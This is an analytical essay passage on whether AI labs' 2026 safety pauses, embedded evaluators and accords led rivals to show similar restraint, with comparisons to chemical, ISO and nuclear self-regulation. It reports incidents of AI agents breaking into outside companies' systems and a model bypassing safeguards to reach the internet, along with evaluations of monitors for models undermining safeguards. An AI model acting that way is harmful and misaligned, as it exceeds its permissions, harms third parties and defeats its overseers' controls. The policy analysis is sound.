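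Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite but came to favour it on balance. They compared three options for a company that cannot meet its own standard. It could pause and, in Anthropic's view, lose its influence. It could invoke its competitor clause, which would tempt it to claim that it added little to the overall risk. Or it could admit the problem and report more, which they thought best. They also thought that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither measure would have required it to fall behind its rivals, so competition does not explain why it left them out.

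Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed to break the old promise. But he objects that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made future coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it but should still answer for breaking its word.

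The old policy gave readers grounds to rely on it. Anthropic had promised to prepare for pauses in training, run exercises for them and warn "internal stakeholders" that they might happen. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, although both had doubted that the company would ever pause. If rivals shared that doubt, the promise probably had little influence on them even before Anthropic dropped it.

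The damage to coordination is hard to measure, but the conditional game helps explain it. A careful rival has to believe that the leader will keep its side of the bargain, and a company that has withdrawn one promise gives it less reason to do so. Mowshowitz also argues that if Anthropic's restraint always depended on others, it should have said so prominently from the start, which would have given rivals more reason to follow. This seems right, because a conditional promise can influence only the companies that know about the condition, and Anthropic had put its condition in a footnote.

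### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic had become and listed nine concerns, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Four were about its pursuit of more capable AI: its own chip team, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's lead role in 26 percent of development tasks. Two were about its commitments, version 3.0 and the separate compliance framework. The other three were about its public conduct. Anthropic had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and drafted a bill that would override significant parts of state law.

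Amodei answered that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the two changes to Anthropic's commitments as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the other three better. He then listed choices from the same year that had lost Anthropic money or political goodwill, which he thought "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Anthropic had supported California's law when regulation was unpopular and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had kept strict biological filters on its models, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the US Department of War, supported export controls and declined to sell to companies based in China.

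Mowshowitz accepts that these choices involved sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them. They are good evidence that Anthropic still practises restraint after withdrawing its promise to pause, but much weaker evidence that its restraint spreads, because the items Mowshowitz summarizes do not include a rival making a comparable sacrifice in response. He notes that OpenAI was withdrawing its support for export controls while Anthropic maintained its own.

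Most of the items on Amodei's list were also decisions Anthropic made case by case. Choices like these can build a reputation over time, and rivals may come to expect similar ones. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next, and it can learn less about that from the 2026 policy than it could from the 2023 policy.

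## Pauses, delays and outside evaluators in 2026: who matched whom

During 2026, AI companies several times gave up something of commercial value, such as months of sales, weeks of training or control over what outsiders could see. A rival that matched one of these acts also had to give something up, so the acts are a more direct test of whether restraint spreads than published frameworks are. The table lists the acts in order. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee.

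| When | Who moved | What they gave up | What prompted it | Who followed, and how soon | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Four months of general sales of its Mythos model | It judged the model too dangerous for the public | No clear follower | A public model of the same class in June |
| July | Over 1,100 employees of frontier developers | Nothing directly | Worry about AI that automates AI research | Staff of rival companies signed together | A request to the US government |
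| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training | Its agents had broken into another company's systems | Anthropic reported a pause 13 days later, after incidents of its own | Training resumed |
| August | Anthropic | Some security tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had reached outside systems during tests | No clear follower | A temporary pause |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Some control over what outsiders see and publish | Faster progress and the summer's incidents | OpenAI promised the same that day | Six METR staff inside Anthropic, announced on 15 October |
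| Late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had got round its safeguards | No clear follower | A broad pause |
| 29 September | Six companies, at the White House | A voluntary promise of outside assessment | Government and public pressure | All signed together | Cited by OpenAI in November |
| By 26 October | Anthropic | At least six weeks of pretraining | Security and alignment, with no incident | No new delay from OpenAI by 30 November | Start moved from November to January at the earliest |
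| 16 November | OpenAI | Some access to its models, data and staff | Its September promise and the White House Accord | Came 32 days after Anthropic's announcement | Agreements with four assessors, on narrower terms |
| Late November | OpenAI | Secrecy about one measure of its progress | Wish for a shared measure | Amodei praised the step | Published figures |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research for 14 days | Worry about AI that builds its successors | No clear follower | An experiment that Anthropic runs itself |

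### Delays before and after the summer's incidents

Anthropic's longest delay came first and involved its Mythos model. In April the company called the model too dangerous for the public, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' critical chronology of Anthropic's warnings. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, came out in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

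This was a large sacrifice if Amodei's estimate is right, but no rival clearly followed. Rivals knew from April that Anthropic was withholding the model, though Amodei made his estimate public only months later. A restricted launch elsewhere would be weak evidence of imitation, because a rival whose model reached similar abilities would have its own reason to restrict it. Google, for example, announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today.

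The pauses in August followed failures inside each company. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Anthropic's models also got into outsiders' systems because an error left a security test connected to the internet. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, based on the company's share filing, Anthropic then suspended certain security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

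OpenAI and Anthropic each had an accident of its own to deal with, so their pausing in the same month is weak evidence that one matched the other. The order of events is also unclear. Anthropic described its pause in a post of 31 August and put its length at several weeks, so it may have begun before OpenAI announced anything. OpenAI's accident may have led Anthropic to look harder at its own tests, but that would be learning from a rival's failure rather than following its restraint. Both pauses were also partly for repairs, which a company has reason to make even if its rivals keep going.

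In September, OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it did so after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The Press Trust of India dated that incident to 20 September, eight days after Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. The incident is enough to explain the pause without Amodei's call. At most, the call may have made such a broad pause easier to justify to investors and staff.

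Anthropic did not visibly match OpenAI's pause at the time. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before OpenAI disclosed the pause. Anthropic's next known delay, to the pretraining of a new model, became public a month later, and the company gave its own reasons for it.

### A call to slow down and a promise matched the same day

Employees of rival companies called for a slowdown before Amodei wrote his September essay. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders among the signatories. Critics replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop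 themselves.

The statement required no company to give anything up, but it shows that people at competing companies already shared the idea, and some of the vocabulary, that Amodei used six weeks later. "Pacing" was a loose term. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when AI above a specified level of ability is developed in a country or worldwide. Amodei used it to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they had done so. Neither meaning sets a speed, so no one can tell whether a company that agrees to pace the frontier is doing it.

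In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing AI development because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but Amodei treated the other two as joint undertakings and noted that some coordination between companies was legally difficult without government support.

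Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. According to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote "we will do the same". Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, did not outline any policy.

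Altman's reply is the clearest statement in this record that one company would do something burdensome because another had committed to it. He named the practice, adopted Anthropic's description of it and made the promise before any government had asked him to. But he also wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", which was plausible because OpenAI was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's example probably shaped his promise, but OpenAI was already looking for steps to take.

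OpenAI also offered practices for others to copy. In a longer statement some days later, reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said the older safety frameworks had focused mainly on the release of finished models. He said OpenAI now also wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument, with evidence, that a training run will be safe, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. Altman hoped other companies would build on this, and said they need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He added that pacing would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, but that progress would remain rapid.

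### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, they had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. It cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

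These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published proposals for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions.

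METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one part of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators at an intermediate level get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Amodei's pledge therefore describes only METR's arrangement, while Anthropic's other evaluators work under terms closer to those companies had previously offered outside testers.

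Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners that regulators station permanently inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose its examiner. The company requires evaluators to own no shares in it and to be financially and operationally independent of it, and METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Those rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be agreeable.

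METR had already been inside Anthropic for a month when Amodei made his pledge, so he was partly promising to make an existing experiment permanent. According to Tech Trenches, METR's staff were there from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

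The report gave the public an outside estimate of something that only Anthropic could measure before. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding is also a weak test of whether the company would tolerate bad news. Faster progress worries people who fear losing control of AI, but it would have appealed to investors two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

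### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer and delivered less than Altman had promised. On 16 November, 65 days after his promise, it announced agreements with four organisations for what it called embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' safeguards and that OpenAI's monitors would detect reasoning behind such behaviour.

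METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within the agreed limits. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

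OpenAI fell short in some of its terms with Apollo. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes to support them. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

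Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks both restrictions matter because staff tell an assessor what it has failed to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can request conversations with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

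The gap between the two companies is smaller if all of Anthropic's evaluators are counted. Apollo has better publication rights at OpenAI than SecureBio has at Anthropic, and OpenAI brought in four organisations at once. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and no assessor at OpenAI appears to have it. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully kept its word, because letting outsiders see so much valuable intellectual property turned out to be expensive and annoying.

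### Whether OpenAI was following Anthropic

On 29 September, after Altman's promise but before OpenAI delivered on it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It gave the companies a separate reason to admit assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its assessors, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise, and reads this as a retreat to the weaker of its two commitments.

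Public and legal pressure on OpenAI was strong too. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced the agreements, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit is unlikely to have produced the agreements, since four organisations could hardly have negotiated terms in a few days, but OpenAI had been under scrutiny since the summer. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit assessors, whereas ITPro concludes that political pressure did. Both can be right, because no law required the agreements but refusing would still have been awkward.

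The terms of OpenAI's agreements look more like an effort to satisfy the accord than to match Anthropic. Anthropic published its arrangement with METR a month before OpenAI announced its own agreements, and METR was a party to both, so OpenAI could have copied the terms. Instead, it limited each assessor to particular questions and models. The accord asked for independent assessment but, as OpenAI describes it, not for employee-like access.

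Anthropic may have influenced other companies through the accord. It had committed to outside evaluators, and Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry." The accord came 17 days after his pledge, and the timing is consistent with the White House having taken up an idea that two leading companies had just endorsed. But the White House also had the summer's incidents to respond to, and outside auditing is a common idea that it could have adopted without Anthropic.

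If the accord were the whole explanation, the four other signatories should be admitting evaluators on roughly the same schedule. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* mentioned only OpenAI as having promised something similar to Anthropic's programme. This slightly favours the view that the September exchange between Amodei and Altman had its own effect. But OpenAI and Anthropic also had the summer's most public incidents, and both already worked with METR, so the comparison does not isolate the promise's effect.

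Anthropic probably affected when OpenAI promised to admit evaluators and how ambitious the promise was, but it had less effect on the access OpenAI actually gave. Safety frameworks spread in a similar way earlier. This time, however, OpenAI gave up some secrecy, and its assessors may publish findings that embarrass it, which favours Anthropic's theory.

This access matters for any later bargain between the companies because, as the two-company game showed, a conditional promise gives a rival reason to be careful only if each side can tell whether the other is careful. Amodei similarly argued that voluntary standards would work better if permanent evaluators could verify them. METR's right to publish without a veto should help OpenAI judge Anthropic. Anthropic will learn less about OpenAI, whose assessors cover selected claims about selected models over four months. Their findings probably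 won't amount to the "strong evidence" about every competitor that Anthropic's 2026 policy requires before its second promise to delay takes effect.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers expressed support more than they made visible sacrifices. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" in his own post. Cheng (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that competing AI companies rarely agree on something so important, but that other forces were still pushing them to speed up.

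Google rolled out four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemic against Amodei's proposals. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases do not show that Google skipped any safeguard, and it may have been delaying something else. Still, four releases in about five weeks suggest that Google was not matching Anthropic's pace.

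Google shared some of Amodei's diagnosis of the risks but apparently did not take his example as a reason to slow its releases. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed regulation for frontier models in July, according to Tech Trenches. Google's behaviour fits the idea that executives favour a common rule but see little reason to act before it arrives.

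Musk had warned about AI for years and agreed with Amodei at once, but Outlook India notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its work. His agreement alone cannot count as following Anthropic's example.

### The delay that no incident forced

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

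Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay to pretraining. The delay is therefore the best test among the year's pauses, because a rival that also delayed would not obviously have been responding to the same accident. He called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it. The setback could be smaller, because staff and computing power can do other work in the meantime, and the finished model need not be delayed by the full six weeks.

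Anthropic disclosed in its share filing of 26 October that it was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month, so OpenAI and Google could have known of the delay five weeks before Amodei publicised it in his essay. Google released Gemini 4 Neon during those weeks, and no rival visibly matched the delay. However, five weeks is a short time in which to change a training schedule, and a company might delay a model without announcing it.

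OpenAI published its own statement hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before moving beyond each threshold. They announced no new delay and cited the September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost".

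The timing does not show that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set out the main idea on 22 November. He proposed measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. OpenAI then made the first move by publishing its own models' scores, although it considered them commercially sensitive. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard, but praising a rival's disclosure is a much smaller step than making one.

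The scores are also hard for rivals to use. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not propose what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

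OpenAI also described the obstacle to matching, saying that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. It said that shared standards should keep cautious companies from falling behind. Amodei wants a law to do this, whereas OpenAI proposed an agreement between developers. Amodei writes that self-regulation by large technology companies cannot be the whole answer. He has a strong interest in the claim that other companies follow Anthropic's example, so his request for a law is good evidence that he does not expect the example to be enough.

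In a smaller experiment, Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait gives staff time to study a model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is between about a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants. The difference roughly indicates how much competition limits what the company will do alone.

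Anthropic's share filing is consistent with this. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would embed evaluators without waiting for others, but thought the rest of its pacing plan had to apply across the industry. He also found that its business plan depended on using AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to do so. The filing predates the 14-day rule, which slows that work a little but does not end it.

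Outsiders cannot easily verify either restriction. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research and when its security is good enough. Embedded evaluators could verify much of this from training schedules and records of which projects used a new model. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge the line between safety and capability research, but, according to Tech Trenches, he did not say that anyone was checking the 14 days. Without such checks, a rival asked to match the restrictions would have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what it gave up.

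### Share sales and favourable rules

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares for much of this period, and its critics think this explains some of its caution. It filed a confidential draft in early June, published its filing on 26 October and began trading on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei presented a delay as a safety measure. The company had listed the same delay among its risks for investors. Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing event, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed them.

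The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic released models and raised money so often that almost any announcement would have fallen near a release or funding round. The October filing is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, and even Tech Trenches thinks the legal risk of a false statement in a prospectus makes it likely that something was delayed. But Anthropic described the purpose in the filing as protecting its model weights and intellectual property from theft, which a company has a commercial reason to do whether or not anyone else becomes safer.

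Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, but the rise is very weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes that day, which obliged index funds to buy the stock. If investors had rewarded the delay, restraint would have cost less than Amodei suggested, and rivals would have had more reason to copy it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower race. A leader can benefit from slowing everybody down in a way that a company in second place cannot. This complicates the test of whether restraint spreads, because rivals that suspect the leader of protecting its position have a reason to discount its example.

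The charge of seeking favourable regulation predates the 2026 pauses. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a strategy of regulatory capture, meaning that it sought rules that would favour itself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Anthropic's leaders sincerely held their views about the dangers of AI, but a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it.

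Tech Trenches argues that government testing, embedded evaluators and a long waiting period would be a relatively light burden for a newly listed Anthropic and a heavier one for a company trying to catch up. Amodei's proposals would cover only developers at or near the frontier, which spares most small companies but not one about to become a serious rival. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Both positions are hard to explain as attempts to escape regulation.

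Anthropic's private lobbying had been less consistent with that. In October, Politico reported that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. The federal government could have asked a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. Amodei's November essay asked for considerably more, but Anthropic made that request in public, after a leak, and without publishing a replacement bill.

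## Voluntary safety programmes in other industries

The AI record covers few companies and has no control group. Some older industries offer better evidence because they have many firms, long records and non-members to compare with members. Researchers have closely studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, the environmental standard ISO 14001, and the inspections that American nuclear operators run through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The programmes differ greatly in the consequences for members that break their commitments.

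### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the most prominent American trade association for chemical companies, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident that killed thousands at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, hurt the reputation of all of them.

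Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 practices. The codes specified what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

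King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the association's members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size, members or not, have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that estimate.

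The association had 130 member firms in the sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Firms were more likely to belong if they were large, well known and focused on chemicals, which gave them the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members also polluted more than comparable firms.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. This difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between members and other firms. The study therefore doesn't show that membership made firms dirtier, but it also provides no evidence that membership made them cleaner.

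The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method, while members' rose by 1 to 11. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by focusing outside attention on the firms that had not joined. If so, a group of companies can influence outsiders with a promise even if the group does not keep it especially well. But public pressure on all chemical firms was growing anyway, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse than they were.

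King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. An association that cannot keep out bad performers attracts firms that want to hide poor performance, and one that cannot observe effort lets members formally adopt the standard without doing the work. A shared code also acts as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless firms look alike to outsiders. This explanation fits the results, but the data cannot confirm it because the programme had no working sanctions throughout the study. Their evidence that sanctions help comes from the nuclear industry.

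By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, and other industries had based programmes on it. In the programme's home country, the industry eventually accepted some outside checking. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry replied to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

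### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001 in 1996. Like Responsible Care, the standard covers how a company manages its effects on the environment but does not limit what it emits. The main difference is that an outside auditor can certify that a site meets ISO 14001. Certification is expensive, but by the end of 2009 more than 220,000 sites in over 150 countries had it.

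Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that firms were more likely to adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. This suggests that the standard spread from buyers to suppliers, because an exporter gains from a certificate its customers recognize. Trade could therefore raise environmental standards, although critics of globalization argue that it pushes countries to lower them.

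This is better evidence for the customer channel in Amodei's theory than anything in the AI record. However, it only concerns certificates, and a site can have one without polluting less. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash looked at conduct in about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. They treat the standard as a club that gives its members a good reputation, which a firm would not get by taking the same precautions alone. That reputation is valuable only if outsiders believe that members earned it, and an independent audit helps to convince them.

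Auditing may not be the reason ISO 14001 worked and Responsible Care did not. The comparison is between different outcomes, legal compliance and emissions cuts, and firms that volunteer for an audit may have been improving already. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the effect of ISO 14001 also depends on how strict a country's own environmental regulations are, which may explain why researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about the standard.

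### INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect plants, grades them, collects good practices and makes recommendations. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about INPO in *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to the operators' discovery that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Much of INPO's influence comes from peer pressure among the operators.

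One of INPO's two stronger forms of support is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence and which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), drawing on Rees, reports that INPO also forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the commission.

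The other is insurance. After the accident, operators set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy, and INPO's inspections affect its premiums. Bad grades can therefore cost an operator money even if the regulator never learns of them.

Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has an interest in this argument, but some of his evidence limits it. The operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and since 1975 a federal law had required them to share the cost of a major accident at any plant. They had to pay only after an accident, and they did not set up an effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. Operators whose fates are linked can also have a reason to hide problems. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, damaging facts about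 both began to emerge, and the two companies abruptly settled under pressure from other operators.

Rees considered INPO highly successful, and the United States has had no comparable reactor accident since. This is limited evidence that INPO improved safety, because accidents are rare, the regulator was active throughout the same period, and all the utilities joined, which left researchers no non-members to compare them with. INPO is probably the most impressive of the three programmes, but researchers have better tests of ISO 14001 and Responsible Care.

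Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join.

### The same conditions in AI

Four conditions seem to matter most in these cases: someone outside the company checks what it does, breaking the promise carries a penalty, one firm's failure hurts them all, and buyers or regulators notice the difference between a careful firm and a careless one. The last column of the table shows where the AI commitments stood in late 2026.

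| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | ISO 14001 | INPO | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Companies assessed themselves | Auditors certify sites | Industry teams inspect plants | Some evaluators, on terms each company negotiates |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Loss of the certificate | Higher premiums, or action by the regulator | Fines in California for breaking a company's own framework |
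| Shared fate | One bad reputation for all | Little | Shared reputation and shared insurance | Growing public distrust, no shared insurance |
| Who notices | A public that could not tell firms apart | Foreign buyers | Regulator and insurer | Recruits, journalists and some regulators |

AI companies have made the most progress on outside checks. Until 2026, each company wrote its own rules and judged its own compliance, much as in Responsible Care. Embedded evaluators have moved Anthropic, and to a lesser extent OpenAI, towards independent inspection. The other signatories of the White House Accord may follow. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They only "aim" to have a board committee review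 their compliance by that date.

These auditors will not be able to compare companies the way INPO's inspectors compare plants, because INPO inspects every plant, whereas each AI company hires its own auditor and has its own framework. David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, says in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a similar job to INPO but without the independence they need.

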